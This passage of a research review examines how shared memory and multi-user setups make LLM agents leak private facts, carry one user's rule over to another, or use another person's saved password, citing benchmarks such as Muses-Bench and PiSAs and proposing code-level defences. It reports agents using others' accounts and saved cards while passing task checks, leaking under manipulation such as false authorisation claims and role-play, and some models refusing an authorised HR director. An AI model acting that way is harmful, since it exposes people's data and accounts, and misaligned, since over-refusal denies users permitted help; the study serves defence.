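The cleaning model deletes "past 12 months" from the question but leaves the query unchanged. The memory entry now pairs an ordinary question about "last year" with code that counts 12 months. The deleted phrase was the only sign that the code was unusual, so the next model that reads the entry is less likely to notice this.

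Cleaning still helped because the agent didn't always copy the code. On eICU, whose database is simpler, it more often wrote its own query and dropped the old rounding or date format. It relied more on the stored example on MIMIC-III, where more than half of the questions require combining three or more tables. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove because they affect the order of steps throughout the code, with no single line to delete.

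Stored code can also spread plain mistakes. One user wanted the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate between the first and last measurements, ignoring whether it rose or fell. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, which was probably wrong even for that user. Cleaning removed the request to ignore direction but kept the code, and a later user got 26 when the correct change was −1.

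Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from the cleaned question. This gives up much of the benefit of remembering a solution, but it removes conventions found only in the code. They also suggest recording who created each entry and why, and checking that the entry still applies before reusing it for someone else. A simpler safeguard is for the agent to state its assumption in the answer. An answer of "2 patients in the past 12 months" would have let the later user spot the error at once.

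Deleting a bad entry may not be enough if the agent has already built other notes on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) describes a study in which removing harmful stored skills restored little of an agent's lost performance, but removing everything derived from them as well restored more. The survey also describes LinEra, a system that records the sources of each note so that deleting a note also deletes everything derived from it. Deletion erased a much smaller share of the notes when each one covered less of the conversation. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the notes when they summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when each covered only four turns.

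### Evidence from newer models

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to run both agents, perform the cleaning step and judge the Slack results. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. A better model may more often treat "for our billing summary" as limiting a rule to billing, but only if the stored entry still contains the phrase.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) provides the closest newer evidence, although it didn't test transfer between users. It examined notes that models wrote after harmless interactions and then used in later tasks. Claude models stated a standing rule in 69% to 94% of their notes about a permission the user had given, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6. Although GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes about permissions, its notes about a user's priorities still led it to take more unsafe actions. These results suggest that models still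 turn a remark about one task into a general rule, which would apply to every user if the memory were shared.

### Facts that leak through a pooled search

Contamination gives a user the wrong rule, but shared memory can also reveal private facts. Many memory systems store everyone's entries together and search them by similarity of meaning. If Bob asks when his clinic appointment is, the closest entry may be about Alice's appointment.

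Mudgal and colleagues (2026) studied this leak with made-up users in an experiment called MemLeak. According to Lin and colleagues, Mudgal's team found that any one of three defences could block it: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each returned entry before the model reads it.

Separate stores are the simplest to reason about, because a search of Bob's store can't find Alice's entries. They also prevent all sharing, useful or not. A filter lets the system keep one store and add the owner to the search:

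```sql
SELECT note FROM memories
WHERE owner_id = $1
ORDER BY embedding <=> $2
LIMIT 5;
```

The `WHERE` line limits the search to the current user's entries, and the `ORDER BY` line ranks them by similarity to the question. If the system instead checks ownership after the search, it finds the five closest entries in the whole store and then discards those that belong to someone else. If all five are Alice's, Bob's agent gets nothing, even when a relevant note of Bob's was sixth. The check is therefore better used in addition to the filter, to remove other users' entries when a search lacks the `WHERE` line.

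Developers sometimes leave out the filter that separates users' memories. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that a memory system called AgentMemory failed its test of separation between users. A later bug report identified a shared search function that didn't filter by agent. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a shared memory with 164 requests that it should have refused, and the similarity search returned forbidden entries for 43.9% of them. The search also missed the right entry in 4 of 28 permitted requests.

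Labeling each entry with a single owner is too crude for group conversations. In the design of *Authorization Before Context* (2026), each entry lists the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The system may use the entry only if everyone who can see the current conversation is on that list. If Alice mentions a plan to Bob, the agent can use it when the two of them talk again, but not after Carol joins. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public entries.

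This protects secrets but doesn't prevent contamination. If an analyst defines "last year" in a meeting that the whole team attends, everyone is entitled to see the definition, but the agent can still apply it to the wrong person's question.

### Using someone else's password

An agent may remember login details as well as facts, so a mix-up between users can change another person's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) therefore separates three events that most tests combine: another user's password reaches the model, the agent uses it, and that user's account changes.

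The experiment used AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 users have accounts with shops, email and payment services. The researchers put all 763 of the users' past logins into one memory and retrieved the five closest entries for each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task needed, those entries included someone else's password. This share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the memory, and only a separate memory for each user brought it to zero.

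The agents rarely acted on what they saw. DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs.

The researchers also built a deliberately risky case. They replaced one of the user's own passwords with another person's and presented it as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Seven models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 families, used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs, and the other person's account changed in up to 43% of runs. The researchers concede that the models were arguably following instructions, because the memory was written in the user's voice and, in this version, told the agent it could log in directly. The test shows how much the wording matters but doesn't estimate how often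 such mistakes happen in real products.

Putting the user's own password next to the wrong one almost eliminated the problem. So did naming the owner. The researchers compared notes that differed only in this way:

```text
Earlier session: logged into Gmail with username ..., password ...
Earlier session for Alice: logged into Gmail with username ..., password ...
```

Across the models and two sets of tasks, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The position of the name mattered too, at least when the memory presented its entries as the user's own records. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent used the wrong account:

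| How the memory presented the password | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | 31 | 31 |
| No owner, plus an instruction to use only the requester's passwords | 13 | 25 |
| Correct owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
| Correct owner at the start | 4 | 3 |
| Requester wrongly named as owner, at the start | 32 | 30 |

The last row shows why a label can't replace access control. The model accepts whatever name the memory contains, so the software has to take the name from the verified login when it writes the entry. Guessing the owner of an unlabelled note later works poorly. A model that had the full list of users identified the owner of 69% of these notes, but it identified none of the owners whose usernames were phone numbers.

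Labels that named the owner in a sentence also led agents to complete three to five fewer of the 35 tasks, even when the memory held only the user's own passwords. It is safer to keep passwords out of the memory and have other software attach the right one after checking who is asking, as the proxy in the web version of Claude Code does for Git.

Ordinary tests can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one, DeepSeek Flash bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests. A developer who runs such a test should check every account the agent could have reached, as well as whether the task succeeded.

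### What a team gains from sharing

Shared memory can go wrong in many ways, which makes a separate memory for each user attractive. But sharing may let an agent reuse a solution that another agent has already found. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ShareMem, a system that shares general methods but keeps each user's preferences private.

They compared it with agents that had the same kind of memory but learned only from their own user. With four models, sharing raised the success rate by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points for individual steps on websites and by 1.3 to 2.5 points for errands such as deliveries and travel. On a test of following coding instructions across several sessions, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

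Adding the user's own preferences helped far more. In the errands test, it raised the success rate from 5.5–8.7% to 17.5–26.9%, so a developer who can build only one kind of memory should store the user's preferences.

Sharing helped most when the user's own agent lacked relevant experience. The gain was 4.1 points when the agent had never learned from the website in question, 1.3 points when it had learned from the relevant website for about half of its tasks, and zero when it had done so for nearly all of them.

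The shared methods also have to be good. When Hu and colleagues replaced correct human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, ShareMem lost 5.9 points and the separate memories lost 1.5. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the gain from sharing.

The researchers also tested a version that shared preferences. It reserved seven of ten places for the current user's preferences and labelled the others as hints from other people. With every model, it did worse than ShareMem on average task success and on the coding test. Google's Gemma 4 scored 50.1 on coding with the shared preferences, 57.6 with ShareMem and 56.9 with only its own user's preferences. An audit of failed answers found that agents applied other people's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to. This test comes closest to repeating the hospital experiment on newer models, and the problem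 persisted.

Owner labels worked much better for passwords than for preferences, probably because a password clearly belongs to one account. A colleague's preferred style for naming functions looks like useful advice even when it is labeled with the colleague's name.

ShareMem avoids the problem by putting only the question to ask in shared memory and keeping each user's answer private. For the hospital agent, the shared entry could be an instruction to check how the user defines "last year", and only the first user's memory would contain "past 12 months". The model can search for preferences, but the software limits the search to the current user's, so a mistaken model can't open someone else's. If the current user has never defined the term, the agent has to ask or state the period it used.

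This still relies on a model to strip personal details from a method before sharing it, and Hu and colleagues measured task success, not leaks. They say that real deployments should require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) offers a way to test those safeguards. It plants private facts in files that an agent may open while doing something else, such as a half-finished loan application called `form.txt`, and checks whether they turn up in another user's memory. Users' survey answers determine which facts count as private, so the same fact can be private for one user and not for another. A cleaning rule that treats everyone alike will therefore either share facts that some users wanted kept private or discard facts that others were happy to share.

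## Tests of whether a model can keep users' information apart

Filtering a shared memory by owner works well when an agent helps one person at a time, but some tasks need several people's information at once. To arrange a meeting for Alice, Bob and Carol, an agent has to compare their calendars. Alice's may show that she is busy at ten because of a medical appointment. Bob needs to know that ten won't work, but not why. If the context contains all three calendars in full, the model has to decide what to leave out of every message it writes.

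Many researchers describe this problem in terms of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) explain in *PrivacyFlow* that five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the principle that governs how and why someone may pass it on. If Alice tells the personnel department about her appointment so that she can arrange leave, the flow fits its setting. If the agent repeats this to Bob, the recipient and the purpose have changed, and Alice never agreed to either. A test therefore has to specify who may learn each fact and for what purpose, rather than just list secret topics.

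### Guarding a salary database

A different team from the one that ran the hospital experiment tested 26 models with a benchmark called Muses-Bench (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*). The usual input format for chat models has only one user role, so when several people write to the same agent, the software has to join their messages into one text with labels such as "Engineer:" and "HR Director:". The model then has to work out from the labels who wanted what.

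In the benchmark, each simulated person has a private session with the agent and a private context, which the agent sees only if that person shares it. A shared context holds things like a table of free meeting times. At each turn, the agent receives everyone's new messages and the shared context, answers each person separately, and decides what to add to the shared context. The software stops people from reading one another's sessions, but the model reads what all of them send.

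Muses-Bench has three tests:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The agent has to follow the person with more authority and carry out the instructions correctly.
- **Access control.** The agent guards something like a salary database. An HR director may see it and an engineer may not, but the engineer can claim false authorisation, apply pressure or propose a role-play.
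- **Meetings.** The agent has to collect each person's availability and find a time that suits everyone required.

The access-control test produces a privacy score, for withholding information from people without permission, and a utility score, for serving people who have it. The table shows six of the models, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
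| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models leaked almost nothing, but they often failed to help the HR director. An agent that refused every request would score 100 on privacy. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance of privacy and helpfulness among the 26 models. Because the scores are averages over people, they may not show how many conversations included a leak. For example, in a closer analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8 and leaked something in 36.3% of conversations.

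Most models leaked more as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8. Scores usually fell during the first six rounds and then levelled off. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100 throughout. A single refusal is weak evidence that an agent will still refuse after nine more attempts.

Models also treated the same user differently when other users were present. Yang and colleagues reran the conversations for four models with only one person writing. GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so its refusals to the HR director came largely from having suspicious messages in the same context. But alone with an attacker, it leaked in 32% of conversations, compared with none when the others were there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, fell three times as far with other users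 present as it did alone with the same attacker. An operator therefore can't assume that a privacy score from one mix of users will hold for another.

### Relevant to the task, or permitted to a person

Because Muses-Bench includes attackers, it is hard to tell what an agent would leak among well-meaning colleagues. *PiSAs*, by Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), has no attackers. The benchmark, revised in October, has 265 scenarios in which a team makes a decision, such as who should take a software task or whether a patient can leave hospital. Everyone cooperates, and every task can be solved without improper disclosure.

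The researchers labeled each item of information by whether the task needs it and who may know it. These labels can differ, as when the personnel department may know about Alice's appointment but nobody needs to know about it to schedule a meeting. Scheduling does require knowing that she is busy at ten, and the people she is meeting may know that.

They compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent sees everything. In the others, each person has an agent that starts with only that person's information, and the agents communicate either through a coordinator or directly with one another. All agents had strong instructions to protect privacy and no long-term memory. These are averages over eight models, calculated from the paper's results:

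| Arrangement | Improper items used or passed on | Restricted items that reached a wrong person | Needed facts found | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% figure comes from a scoring rule. Because everyone uses the same agent, the benchmark counts every restricted item as exposed, whether or not the agent repeated it. The other two figures in that column were measured. The benchmark counts a leak of either kind if it happened in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower.

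Dividing the information reduced improper disclosure, partly because the agents shared less of everything, including facts they needed. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs had at least one fault, depending on the model and arrangement, though a run counted as faulty if it missed even one needed fact.

Better design helped, but the model's judgement still limited the results. When Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, it passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for Alice's absence, and 42.9% of items that looked useful but had no legitimate place in the decision.

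These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the benchmark is stricter than most people. Three annotators checked a sample of 599 items, and the majority disagreed with the benchmark on 81. In 80 of those cases, the majority accepted an item that the benchmark had marked as improper, often a needed fact with a private detail attached.

In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and agents in direct contact, the researchers gave each agent its own notes and a store that all the agents could read and write. With this memory, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts. But the share of restricted items that reached someone without permission rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The strongest instructions told agents to write to the store only what the whole team was authorised to see.

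The agents exchanged fewer messages because they could read the memory store instead, so fewer improper items appeared in messages. Information was now leaking through the store, which a check of the conversation would miss. Without the second label, the result would have looked like an improvement.

### What the newest models might change

PiSAs includes two models from the autumn of 2026, and neither is reliable. When working as a single agent, Claude Fable 5.1 used or passed on 40.3% of improper items and GPT-6 Astra 19.3%. When agents communicated directly, both models leaked about 11–12%, but Fable 5.1 made the correct decision in 71.1% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in only 41.9%.

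Newer versions of a model often do better, but not always. Kimi K3 improperly disclosed fewer items than Kimi K2.5 in every arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 14 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on privacy in Muses-Bench. However, GPT-5.4 had a lower privacy score than GPT-5.2.

Muses-Bench has no results for the GPT-6 family, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. PiSAs doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and it doesn't test any Gemini model as an agent. The PiSAs memory experiment used only GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether a stronger model would be more careful about what it writes to a shared store.

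### Why a reset hides leaks between sessions

Even a model with perfect scores on these tests could leak one user's information to another in a later session. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a cooking assistant that stores User A's grocery budget and mentions it to User B in a different session. This breaks a rule they call data isolation. Software should be able to trace each piece of information in an outgoing message to its sources, and every source must have permission to send it to every recipient. In simplified code:

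```python
allowed = all((source, recipient) in permissions
              for source in sources_of(item)
              for recipient in recipients)
```

The budget came from User A, and no permission lets A's budget flow to User B, so the result is false.

Most benchmarks reset the agent's context between tasks. This makes scores easier to compare because no task affects the next, but it also deletes User A's budget before User B arrives. The assistant then can't leak the budget, so it passes however badly its memory separates the two users. PiSAs has the same limit because its memory lasts for a single run. OpenClaw, which by default puts everyone's direct messages in one session, would pass a test that cleared the session between users.

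A test for this leak can use distinctive markers, as the two-tenant test for MCP servers does, but it has to keep the stored state between Alice's session and Bob's. It should cover every store that outlives a session, including summaries.

The `sources_of` step is much harder to build than the line of code suggests. Siu and colleagues present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. Software can easily record that a database row belongs to User A, but once a model has turned the row into "keep it cheap this week", nothing marks those words as User A's.

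### Leakage between cooperating agents

When several agents share a task, information can reach more recipients. Suppose a client gives a case worker's agent a medical diagnosis that the agent is allowed to have. The agent asks a scheduling agent for help and includes the diagnosis in the request. The scheduling agent has now received the diagnosis without permission, even though nobody attacked either agent.

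*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, October 2026) measured how often this happens in 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, each run with two to ten agents in different arrangements. The task, the protected information and the original permissions stayed the same, and the added agents had no permission to see the protected information.

About 61–63% of scenarios had an unauthorised disclosure somewhere, whatever the arrangement of agents, but the arrangement affected how far the information travelled. With no attacker, the disclosed information reached an added agent in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9% when seven agents formed a two-level hierarchy. The original two-agent arrangement had no added agents, so its figure is zero by definition.

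These results came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and the rate varied greatly between models. In the larger arrangements it was 57–66% for GPT-5 mini and 9–12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded structured details such as dates of birth or account numbers, but it forwarded criminal histories in 63.6% of cases. An operator who tests only with account numbers could easily and wrongly conclude that such a system is safe.

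The software that connects the agents also affects how far information spreads. With LangGraph, a widely used framework that lets agents share a common state, information that had to pass through an intermediate agent still reached an added agent in 60.3% of runs. With AutoGen, where agents pass messages, the figure was 2.8%. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that a value gets lost when one model has to repeat it to the next, while a common state keeps it available to all agents, although they didn't isolate this cause. AutoGen would presumably lose needed facts in the same way, so its low figure doesn't reflect a privacy feature.

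### Instructing the model or filtering in code

The simplest defence is to tell the model to protect privacy. Staab and colleagues tested this with three models, each acting for one user and able to access mail, a calendar and notes. The instruction changed the share of steps without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. Giving models more information about users didn't reliably help either. The Muses-Bench researchers gave four models a verified list of everyone's identity and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. One model clearly followed instructions better, and another clearly did worse.

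Making the model plan its disclosures works better. In the PrivacyFlow system, a model lists each piece of information it intends to send, who would receive it, and what the recipient could infer from it. It then approves the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user. This cut the number of leaking steps by 53–80% across six models. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash took nearly four times as long with this system and still leaked information in a quarter of its task sequences, which average six steps. No code stops the model that carries out the plan from sending something that isn't on the approved list.

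Ogundoyin and Ikram use a filter, RECONS, that is separate from the acting agent. It looks for protected values in the agent's output, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and encrypts, replaces, rewrites or deletes those the recipient may not have. Without a filter, 96.7% of the values that needed protection remained exposed, compared with 29.25% with RECONS. Deleting every detected value left a similar 28.3% exposed, but it also removed most of the values that recipients were entitled to see. RECONS kept 94.1% of these permitted values, though they came from only ten scenarios. The paper also gives a system with no filter a score of 0% on this measure, which is odd because such a system deletes nothing.

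In a preliminary check, the permission rule blocked all 2,092 values that the filter had detected, that needed protection, and that had a known recipient. Of the remaining exposures, 95.5% were values the detector had never flagged. Information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, remained exposed in 55.7% of cases, compared with 23.3% for values with a fixed format.

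Code is therefore most reliable before the model reads anything, while the software still knows where each item came from. In the salary example, the program can check the verified login and load the figures only for the HR director:

```python
def salary_context(user):
    if user.role != "HR Director":
        return ""
    return load_salary_summary()
```

Each person's request should also have its own context. The engineer then can't trick the model into revealing the figures, because the engineer's context doesn't contain them. The HR director will probably get better help too, because GPT-5.2 was much more helpful to authorised users when nobody else was writing.

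Scheduling a meeting does require combining people's information, but the software can reduce it first:

```python
busy = [{"person": e.owner, "start": e.start, "end": e.end}
        for e in calendar_events]
```

The model learns that Alice is busy from ten to eleven but never receives the title of the appointment. PiSAs supports this approach. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed far less when the researchers gave it a version of each needed fact with the private detail removed, along with a warning about that detail. They note that this assumes someone already knows which details the task needs. A developer knows this for a calendar, because the times and the title are in separate fields, but separating the needed details from the private ones in an email where Alice explains why she can't come again takes a model's judgement.

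The meeting test in Muses-Bench suggests that an agent doesn't need to talk to everyone at once. Four models found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser did all the talking, answering from the participants' calendars, than when the models dealt with each participant.

The agent does lose some ability to help, because when no common time exists, it can't tell that Bob's gym session could move and Alice's appointment probably couldn't. Alice could mark the entry as fixed without giving a reason, and the software could pass that mark to the model. Code also can't recognise every indirect disclosure. In one of Staab and colleagues' early trials, a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review by mentioning "remediation actions", although it never mentioned the audit itself. A model that considers what each recipient already knows has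 some chance of catching that, so such a check is worth running on whatever the code has allowed through.
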